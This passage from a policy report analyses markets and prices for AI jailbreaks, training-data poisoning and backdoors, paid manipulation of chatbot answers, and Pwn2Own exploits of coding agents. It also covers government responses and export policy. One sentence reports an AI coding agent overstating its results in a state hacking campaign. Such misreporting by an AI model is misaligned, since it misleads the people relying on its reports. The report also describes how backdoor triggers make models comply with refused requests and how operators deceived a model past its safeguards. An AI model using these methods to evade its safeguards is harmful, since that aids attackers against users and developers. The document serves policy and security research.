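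The two trades look more alike at the cheap end. Hughes and colleagues found that most forum members rely on ready-made scripts. The scripts' writers sell them while they work and give them away once they lose their value. Prompts seem to lose their value within days, and some people give them away from the start. Lin and colleagues found a conventional computer worm on sale for $399, twice the price of the most expensive AI service in their study.

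Stolen AI accounts have more in common with other stolen logins than with exploits. Rapid7 points out that every valuable and widely used technology eventually develops a criminal market for stolen access. Stolen AI accounts are interchangeable, and sellers offer software that checks whether each one still works. Exploits and good jailbreaks are harder to compare with one another. None of these researchers reports a criminal paying thousands of dollars for a jailbreak on its own.

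## Poisoning and attacks on AI agents: experiments, contests and commercial offers

Poisoning and prompt injection are different goods from jailbreaks because they let an attacker reach other users of a model. Marketing companies in China openly sell a mild form of poisoning for hundreds or thousands of dollars. A hacking contest has paid $40,000 for one flaw in an AI agent, a system that can run programs and handle files for its user.

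### What it costs to poison a model

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could do this. The big public image collections were lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who trained a model on them had to download the pictures. Some addresses were on expired domains, which an attacker could buy and use to serve different pictures, and hardly anyone checked that the pictures had not changed.

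In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, for $60. That is 40,000 images at less than a fifth of a cent each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of ten collections, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Earlier attacks had often succeeded with control of only 0.01% of the data, but in the study that reported this, the attacker could also change the images' captions.

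These prices no longer apply. Carlini and colleagues warned the collections' maintainers, and six of the ten added a check that detects changed pictures. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on such a collection.

Attackers also turned out to need less material than expected. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is by Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

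At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the same model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so this kind of backdoor is a jailbreak that works only for people who know the trigger.

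None of this establishes a price for a backdoor in a leading model. Writing 250 web pages costs very little, but getting them into a developer's training set and past its filters may be expensive. Souly and colleagues skipped that step by adding the documents themselves. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and the backdoor made it produce gibberish, which few buyers would want. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

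### What a buyer could check

Suppose someone offers to plant a backdoor in a large developer's next model. The seller has to publish the material, and the developer has to collect it, keep it after filtering, train on it for months and then release the model. The buyer can't observe any of the steps before release. If the trigger then does nothing, the buyer can't tell whether the seller planted bad documents, planted none, or planted good ones that the developer discarded. A dishonest seller could take money from many buyers and have months to disappear before any of them could test the backdoor.

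The number of documents needed to poison a model hardly depends on the model's size, so the seller could train a small model on the same documents and let the buyer try the trigger. This would show that the documents can work, but not that the developer will train on them.

Once the model is released, the buyer can easily check the backdoor by typing the trigger. The natural contract would therefore leave the money with a middleman until release day. Suppose a working backdoor would be worth $1 million to the buyer on release day, a year from now, and the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth about $90,000 today. A seller who accepts payment only on success bears the risk of failure and waits a year for the money.

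If a backdoor did work, other people would be very unlikely to rediscover it, because they would have to guess the trigger. Zero-day buyers want this low risk of rediscovery but can't get it. In the fine-tuning experiments, similar phrases mostly failed to set off the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss one, so d in the pricing formula would be close to zero. But the seller also knows the trigger and could sell it again, so a buyer able to plant its own documents would have good reason to do so.

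### Paid manipulation of chatbot answers

Companies in China sell a form of poisoning that avoids the long wait, because it mostly targets what a chatbot looks up rather than what it has learned. The trade calls this generative engine optimization, or GEO. According to KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?*, an agency typically writes 40 to 50 articles that mention a client's product and places them on web portals and local news sites. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may then find these articles and repeat what they say. Agencies usually bill per keyword or question and charge from several thousand to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

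The trade became notorious in March 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV featured it in its annual consumer-rights programme. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the programme's demonstration, in which an industry insider used software bought on an ordinary shopping site to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing". A popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours of the first fake reviews, and three days later several others were too.

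Sellers offer such services on Taobao and JD.com, two of China's largest shopping sites, at $520 to $4,765 for three months. One company in the programme claimed more than 200 clients in a year and, according to CGTN (2026), promised a place among the top three results on almost any AI platform. If each client bought one three-month subscription at those prices, the company took in between about $100,000 and $950,000, and even the lower figure is more than three times WormGPT's known revenue.

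The Apollo-9 was an easy case because nobody else had written about it, whereas a new toothpaste has to compete with thousands of existing pages and other companies' campaigns. CCTV also had an official message to deliver. China Media Project places the programme within a coordinated state campaign about the dangers of "AI poisoning", a phrase that officials also apply to foreign ideas.

Sellers doubt that the service works reliably. Chen Mo, who runs an agency, told KrASIA that a client kept appearing in the answers to his test questions, but the client tried another device and saw competitors. A model update can undo a campaign's results overnight. Chen found it very hard to prove that his work had produced results, and has cut back this part of his business. A manager at a state-owned company had several million yuan to spend but found few agencies willing to take the job.

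### Closer to search spam than to exploit sales

Many GEO sellers used to work in search-engine optimization, which pushes websites up Google's or Baidu's results. One told Jiemian News, for its article *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers*, that conditions resemble the early search-engine era. The comparison fits the economics well, because a GEO client wants as many people as possible to see the result, whereas an exploit buyer pays for a secret. GEO doesn't depend on a single flaw that can be hidden or fixed, so clients pay for continuing work and have to start again when the model changes.

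Sellers don't have scarce knowledge either. A marketing director quoted by KrASIA guessed that 500 to 1,000 firms had entered the business. Places in an AI's answer are scarce, since only three products can be in the top three. A seller that promises a top-three place to four rival clients for the same question can't deliver to all of them, and each client's spending raises the amount the others need to spend. The founder of one firm told CCTV that businesses love the service and hope their competitors won't use it.

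Developers are responding much as search engines did. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, marks trusted media with verified badges and has a partnership with a financial news outlet. Some developers may also openly sell places in their answers, which agencies now sell covertly. Perplexity has said it will label sponsored content, and ChatGPT and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, have tested product links. If a company can buy a labelled place, it has less reason to pay an agency for an uncertain one. Chinese industry bodies also treat the matter partly as an advertising problem. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) lists the China Advertising Association among the groups preparing standards.

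The poisoning prices here are all for influencing what chatbots recommend, and they are what sellers ask or say they charge. We can infer almost nothing from them about what a secret backdoor would cost.

### Why an attack on an agent resembles a zero-day

A planted page does more damage when the system that reads it can act. A coding agent reads a project's files, looks things up on the web and runs commands on a programmer's computer. An attacker who plants a file that makes the agent run a malicious program may get the programmer's passwords and source code. The programmer has done nothing unusual and may never notice. The attacker can reuse the trick on other people until the vendor learns of it and releases a fix.

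The rules of Pwn2Own, a contest at which hackers attack fully updated products in front of judges, distinguish flaws in AI agents from jailbreaks. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, gives vendors 90 days to fix the flaws before it discloses them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that an attack on a coding agent must start from something the contestant controls, such as a web page, and succeed while the agent is doing a common task. Jailbreaks that cross no security boundary don't count, nor do attacks that work only if the user has switched off the agent's protections.

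Agent exploits are still harder to hide than phone exploits, because the planted text usually passes through the model developer's servers. In the pricing formula, the risk that a single use leads to a fix is probably higher than for a phone exploit and lower than for a jailbreak. Frequent updates can also break an exploit by accident. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama changes so often that a contestant may spend weeks on an exploit only to find it fails on the latest version.

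The contest prices also only partly reflect the value of prompt injection, because many of the winning attacks exploited conventional bugs in the software around the model. One attack on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was an argument injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to a command as if it were one of the command's settings. The vendor can fix that in a few lines of code, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model that follows an attacker's instructions in the text it reads.

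The closest thing to a contest price for manipulating an assistant was a $50,000 bonus for an attack on a Microsoft Office program that also made Microsoft's Copilot leak data or take actions. The bonus was more than twice the maximum OpenAI or Google pays for a prompt injection in its ordinary bounty program, but the published results don't list anyone as winning it.

### Results at Pwn2Own

Contestants tried to hack coding agents eleven times in Berlin in May 2026. The table adds up the daily results that Childs (2026) published in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent.

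| Target | Attempts | Worked with a new flaw | Worked with a known flaw | Failed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

Ten of the eleven attacks worked, which suggests these products were not hard for skilled people to break. Five of the ten used a flaw that the vendor or an earlier contestant already knew about. That share is far above the rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues found for browsers and Android, but the sample is small, and contestants preparing for the same event are especially likely to find the same flaws. Even so, a buyer of a coding-agent exploit could not be very confident of being its only owner.

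According to Trend Micro, the flaws were so alike because the agents rely on common developer tools that can do far more than an agent needs, and because they ask users to approve risks that many can't judge. One idea may therefore work against several companies' products, which makes an exploit more useful to a buyer but also easier for others to rediscover.

The payment rules lower the price of a flaw that several people can find. The first new flaw in Codex earned $40,000 and later ones earned $20,000 each. The one Codex entry that used a known flaw earned $10,000, so a known flaw apparently halved the prize again. A random draw decides the order, so a team could receive $10,000 instead of $40,000 for the same work. The average over all eleven attempts was about $18,600.

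Attacks on older targets earned much more. A team won $175,000 for breaking out of the protected area in which Microsoft's Edge browser runs web pages, and Childs lists $200,000 for an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Attacks on coding agents earned about 16% of the $1,298,250 in prizes that Childs reports for the whole event.

The prize for Codex was the same in October, when the contest moved to Ireland. Antipov (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database* that a Japanese team won $40,000 with the argument injection, a single flaw. On the same day, another team won $40,000 for breaking into a hub for Philips smart lights, which took seven flaws. The prizes reflect what the organisers and their sponsors want tested rather than how much work an attack takes.

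Phone exploits were still worth far more. Zero Day Initiative offered $300,000 for taking over Google's Pixel 10 phone remotely, according to its schedule, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Exploits for that phone earned $560,000, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*. The whole event paid $1,262,000 for 98 flaws, according to Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*. That is about $12,900 per flaw, less than half the $27,600 average in Berlin, but the two events had different targets, so the difference isn't evidence of falling prices.

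There is better evidence that finders are plentiful. The Berlin contest drew so many entries that the organisers had to turn people away. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) limits the Ireland contest to 80 entries and admits only people who have already earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, plus up to ten newcomers. An organiser with more sellers than it can handle does not need to raise its prices. AI probably adds to the supply. All the Berlin contestants whom Trend Micro's researcher asked had used language models in their work, often to look for flaws, although most of the suspected flaws were false alarms.

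### What a secret agent exploit might sell for

Pwn2Own pays for flaws that vendors will fix, so its prizes are a poor guide to what a government would pay for a secret flaw. Both kinds of price exist for phones, which allows a rough comparison. Brokers have recently advertised $2.5 million to $5 million for an Android exploit chain, about 8 to 17 times Pwn2Own's Pixel prize, and they usually pay 30 to 70% of what they advertise. If the same ratios held for Codex, a secret exploit would sell for about $100,000 to $470,000.

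That estimate assumes that governments rank phones and coding agents as the contest's organisers do, which they may not. Nearly every target carries a phone, and few people use a coding agent. But a programmer's computer can be a way into software that millions of people install, which an intelligence service or a criminal gang might value highly.

Rediscovery points towards the lower end of the range or below it. If an exploit brings in $1 million a year and lasts three months on average, the pricing formula values it at about $244,000, a small fraction of the value of one that lasts seven years. A buyer who knew that five teams had rediscovered working attacks on Claude or Codex might hire one of those teams to look for another attack.

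The evidence for this consists of a dozen contest entries and a few bounty limits. It includes no record of a secret sale, so a single leaked contract for an agent exploit would be more informative than all of it.

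## Case reports: how governments and developers have acted on jailbreaks

We have no leaked contracts, so we have to judge developers and governments as possible buyers by how they respond to jailbreaks. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Fable 5, which went off the market three days after its release because of one jailbreak.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give its user something close to Mythos 5.

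Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day.

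On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

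The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Officials also complained that Anthropic had brushed off their first calls, which a source close to the company denied.

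Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says that the government's letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration Anthropic saw were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration.

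Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but two outside experts also played down the danger. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy to carry out. Kahn (2026) reports that the technique came down to three words, and that Moussouris thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The government has published no evidence that would let outsiders test its stronger claim.

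On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. A user who tries the technique may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8.

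### Worth little to an attacker, costly to the developer

If Anthropic's tests were right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, so they had no reason to pay for it. It wasn't scarce either, since 0DIN found that 11 of the jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5, though 91 and 130 had worked on earlier models.

Anthropic lost its best product, Fable 5, for more than two weeks because of the same jailbreak. Axios' *Scoop* reports that developers' automated work froze partway through and that companies rushed to replace the model with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now knew that the government could switch off its main product overnight.

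*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after its share sale. The pessimistic estimate, which FutureSearch gave Anthropic a 10% chance of falling below, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion during the suspension, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. The central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected in June, so the lasting harm may have been modest. But even a loss of 0.001% of $1.1 trillion is $11 million, far more than any known price for a jailbreak.

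The suspension had other causes besides the jailbreak. Months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had been giving Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved. Just Security, a legal website, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

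OpenAI's experience a month later supports that doubt. The universal cyber jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 Sol were more serious than a narrow bypass, yet the model went on general sale in July. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, noted that the findings followed the same pattern as those that led to Fable 5 being taken offline. OpenAI did have to begin with a limited preview under an arrangement with the government. But the comparison suggests that how much a jailbreak harms the model's developer depends heavily on who hears about it and what they already think of the company.

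### Extortion, short selling and sabotage

When a flaw can cost the system's owner far more than an attacker could earn by exploiting it, people may try to profit from the threat of harm. We know of no documented case of extortion, short selling or sabotage by a rival that used a jailbreak, but the incentives for each are easy to work out.

If a developer believes that publication of a particular jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing a suspension that would cost it $1 billion, removing that risk would be worth $10 million, almost 300 times Anthropic's top bounty for a biology jailbreak. But an extortionist can't remove the risk, because they would still know the jailbreak after being paid, and somebody else might report the same one. They would also need to prove that the jailbreak works, and a demonstration would leave a record that the developer could use to build a fix. Publication after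 that might still embarrass the developer, but it would be much less likely to cause a suspension.

A short seller can profit from a flaw without selling it, by betting that the company's shares will fall. In August 2016 the security company MedSec took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart implants to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against the shares and then published the claims. The shares fell about 5% that day. With a fall of that size, a $10 million bet would earn about $500,000 before costs, ten times OpenAI's top reward for a jailbreak.

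Nobody could make this bet directly against Anthropic in June, because the company was still private. Its shares have since become available to the public, but most jailbreaks would probably not move the price, because people publish them all the time and investors have already read about the danger. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company's prospectus warned that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. A short seller would need a jailbreak likely to provoke officials, and the contrast between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is to predict which ones will.

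One researcher had an opportunity of this kind and complained in public instead. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that he and colleagues described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the share sale, he tried one again, and the same prompts still worked. If his account is right, that jailbreak kept working for about four months after he reported it, far longer than the ones traded on criminal forums.

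Rival developers could gain more than short sellers, since some of Anthropic's customers switched to other models in June. Amazon also develops AI models, but its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a reason not to harm the company, and it reported the jailbreak to Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. A developer that wanted to harm a rival would have little reason to buy a jailbreak, because it employs people who can find them. It would also risk retaliation, since every developer's models can be jailbroken.

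### Finders who want something other than money

Some of the best-known jailbreakers have shown little interest in selling. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what were supposedly Anthropic's instructions to the model. Anthropic disputed that this was a serious breach, and at the end of June it still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the reported ones were minor.

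In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it. We don't know what became of it, and outsiders can't judge the claim while the jailbreak stays private. Keeping it secret would preserve its value, because the developer can't easily block what it hasn't seen. But someone hoping to sell it quietly would avoid announcing it, as Pliny did, because that warns the developer to start looking. Pliny's main reward seems to be status among other jailbreakers, and a believable claim can earn some of that without a sale or a bounty.

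Other finders publish because they are angry with a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products, and they expect some jailbreakers to do the same for attention, revenge or to force a quick fix. They also quote a person with relevant skills who was put off OpenAI's biology bounty by its confidentiality agreement. Someone who publishes a jailbreak lowers prices by giving buyers a free substitute, while someone who refuses both to publish and to sell raises them by making good jailbreaks scarcer.

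### Governments that find their own jailbreaks

The American and British governments already have as many jailbreaks as they are likely to need, because their own staff look for them. Teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards and reported them to the company. Anthropic writes that the teams also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

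CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the British institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. With Fable 5, it found a jailbreak that worked for a single exchange within hours, and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count that jailbreak as universal, since it said in June that no tester had found a universal one.

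A hostile intelligence service wouldn't get the same help from developers, but it could hire people with similar skills. Even 700 hours of expert work would cost only about $50,000 at the labour rate used earlier, which is cheap by the standards of espionage. The service would then have a trained team that could replace the jailbreak when the developer blocked it. If it bought the jailbreak instead, it would depend on the seller for a replacement.

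This argument is weaker for small countries and for states that need results quickly. A police force that buys phone exploits because it can't make them might buy jailbreaks for the same reason. But it would first need a task where a forbidden answer is more useful than an ordinary one. Most police work with AI, such as translating or summarising messages, doesn't require a jailbreak.

### What state hackers have done with hosted models

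State-backed hackers use the big developers' models. In January 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that groups linked to Iran, China, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model, mostly for ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code. Some made low-effort attempts to get past the safeguards with public jailbreak prompts, and failed. Google saw no sign of the customised attacks that a well-funded buyer could have ordered. Infosecurity Magazine's 2026 article on Google's findings again described state hackers using Gemini in their campaigns.

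Anthropic disclosed the most serious public case in November 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations that September, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators got past the safeguards by deceiving the model themselves, and Anthropic did not report that they had bought a jailbreak.

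The case also shows that using a hosted model created problems for the spies that a better jailbreak would not have solved. Anthropic noticed the campaign, spent about ten days tracing it, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Claude also exaggerated some of its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

Those reports describe only the misuse that the companies caught. A group with an excellent private jailbreak would be least likely to appear in them, so we learn more from them about careless operators than careful ones. But they show that at least one capable state group misused a model without buying a jailbreak.

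Armed groups with far fewer resources seem to rely on training too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, has been teaching its members to jailbreak AI models to help with weapons and attack planning. Such a group can evidently teach its members to jailbreak a weakly guarded model, but it can't teach them to write a phone exploit.

### Other ways for a government to get the same help

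A government that wants forbidden help from an AI has several alternatives to buying a jailbreak.

| Alternative | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model of its own | States with strong AI developers, mainly the US and China | Costs far more than any jailbreak |
| An open-weight model | Any state | Some months behind the best hosted models |
| A stolen account | Any state willing to use one | The safeguards stay on and the developer can read the requests |
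| Approved access with fewer safeguards | States and companies that the developer trusts | The developer can watch the work and end it |
| A jailbreak its own staff find | Any state with a few skilled testers | The developer can read the requests and block the technique |

A jailbreak of a hosted model doesn't give intelligence services the secrecy they pay for in a phone exploit. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a foreign agency that used a jailbreak would be sending its plans to an American company. An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Demand for such models has produced an open trade, in which a company called Abliteration advertises "unrestricted AI" to the public. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company released a cheaper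 version in October 2026.

Approved access competes most directly with jailbreaks of the strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software, began in April 2026 with 12 partners and soon added about 40 American software companies. Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and then added about 50 to the list. If none of these overlap, more than 200 organisations had access or approval by June. Federal agencies were among those that regained access on June 26 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic has also promised designated government partners early access to new models and their safeguards.

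Such access can be worth far more than a jailbreak. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits, working under an OpenAI preview programme, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated inside another one. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the model succeeded three times, and that its third route used three zero-days. An agency with this kind of access can produce software exploits and then use them without the developer watching.

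Limits on approved access might lead some governments back to jailbreaks. Anthropic cut off one global telecommunications company at the US government's request, so a foreign customer can lose access for political reasons. Herrera and Nolan write that foreign governments were clamouring for Mythos after its release. A state with neither access to Mythos nor a comparable model of its own would gain most from a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. By this reasoning, Russia, Iran and North Korea seem the most likely buyers, but their experienced hackers would probably try to find a jailbreak before paying for one.

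Governments can also change suppliers. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other developers. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). A jailbreak would have been a poor basis for that work because Anthropic could have closed the accounts at any time.

### No known purchase by a government or broker

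We know of no public record of a government or a broker buying a jailbreak. The lack of records is weak evidence that no such sales take place, because the best records of the exploit trade were unlikely to include them. Hacking Team's emails leaked in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released, and the Williams case concerned stolen software components.

How much we can infer from the lack of public reports depends on how often secret sales leak. Suppose each sale has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none leaked would be about 90% for 10 sales, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. The lack of reports would then be good evidence against many hundreds of sales, but weak evidence against a few dozen. If only one sale in a thousand leaks, then even with 500 sales, probably none would become public.

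A purchase could also be hard to recognise. A contractor could build a jailbreak into a hacking tool, much as resellers build exploits into spyware, or use the jailbreak to run an agency's requests on its behalf. The contract would then be for software or consulting, and the agency might not know that it had paid for a jailbreak.

Brokers' advertisements may reveal demand sooner than leaks do, because a broker has to tell finders what it wants to buy. If a broker began offering large sums for jailbreaks, that would show it expected to find customers, though the advertised figure, like Operation Zero's $20 million, could be far above what the broker paid.

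## Policy levers: what was tried on zero-days and what would carry over

Governments have tried for more than a decade to restrain the trade in software exploits. Their measures can change the price of a flaw, the number of people who look for flaws and report them, or the harm a flaw does once someone has it. One measure can have more than one of these effects. Fixing a jailbreak quickly, for example, limits the harm it does and also lowers its price.

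| Lever | Experience with zero-days | Main effect to expect on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Hindered some sales and alarmed researchers | Very little |
| Sanctions on brokers | Too recent to measure | Supply, if large sellers emerge |
| Voluntary codes | Little visible change | Very little |
| Review of flaws that governments hold | Some disclosures, with loopholes | Harm |
| Legal protection and a clearinghouse | Less risk of prosecution, and coordinated fixes | Supply of reports, and harm |
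| Public fund | Proposed but never tried at full scale | Price and supply of reports |
| Safeguard standards | No close equivalent | Fewer jailbreaks at higher prices |
| Duties to report and fix | New in the EU | Harm |
| Liability | Weak for most software | What developers offer finders |
| Identity checks | No close equivalent | Attackers' search costs |
| Recall | Impractical for phones | Harm, at a high cost to users |

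### Export licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls on systems that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it, but not on the software itself. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take or change data or to run instructions supplied from outside.

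When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar export controls in May 2015, security researchers objected that "technology for developing" an exploit also covers the explanation a researcher sends a foreign vendor to help it fix a flaw. A company with staff in several countries might have needed a licence to discuss a bug internally. HP, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of that autumn's Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Commerce withdrew the draft, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American rule did not take effect until 2022, with a broad exception for security work.

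Licensing did affect some sellers. In 2016, the year after the leak of Hacking Team's emails, Italy revoked the company's general export licence, so it needed permission for each sale outside Europe. But licensing restrains a company only if its government is willing to refuse a licence. Governments also still seem unsure how to apply the controls, since *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) was clarifying this for them more than twelve years after the agreement.

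Wassenaar's definition fits jailbreaks badly. A prompt is not software in the ordinary sense. The definition also covers protections that keep code from running unsafely, while a jailbreak gets past a model's training or its classifiers. A planted file that makes a coding agent run a malicious program comes much closer to fitting, because it makes a computer carry out an outsider's instructions.

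Even with a better definition, export controls could not contain a short prompt. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it abroad. The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 reportedly came down to three words, which a traveller could memorise. Export controls also generally exempt published material. A finder who couldn't get a licence to sell a jailbreak could publish it instead, which would make it free to everyone.

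Governments could instead control the tools around the prompt, such as software that searches for jailbreaks automatically. That would follow Wassenaar's approach of controlling delivery systems, and it would raise the same objection as in 2015, that controls hinder defensive research. FAR.AI uses such software to test safeguards, so a licensing rule would slow its work while criminals ignored the rule.

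### Sanctions and voluntary codes

On February 24, 2026, the US imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's stolen exploits, and on its head, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that the Treasury acted under an existing order on cyberattacks. For the first time, the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which punishes the theft of trade secrets. The sanctions generally forbid Americans to deal with the broker and freeze any property it has under US jurisdiction.

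Operation Zero, a Russian broker with Russian government customers, can survive without American banks. The sanctions probably put more pressure on finders than on the broker, because an American who sells to Operation Zero now breaks the law even if the exploit is their own work. Some finders will refuse to sell, and others will want more money for the risk. Neither effect is visible in published prices yet, because the broker's latest known offers date from August 2025, before the sanctions.

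Sanctions need a named target with a business worth disrupting. Most people who offer jailbreaks use pseudonyms on forums, and many charge nothing. Large resellers of stolen AI access are better targets because they need a steady way to collect payments. The trade-secrets law would rarely apply to jailbreaks, because a user who finds one has not stolen it from anyone. It might apply to an employee who sold a developer's internal collection of jailbreaks.

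Britain and France have tried persuasion through the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort they launched in 2024 to restrain "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites British intelligence figures that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities. Twenty-seven countries have signed the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is voluntary and non-binding.

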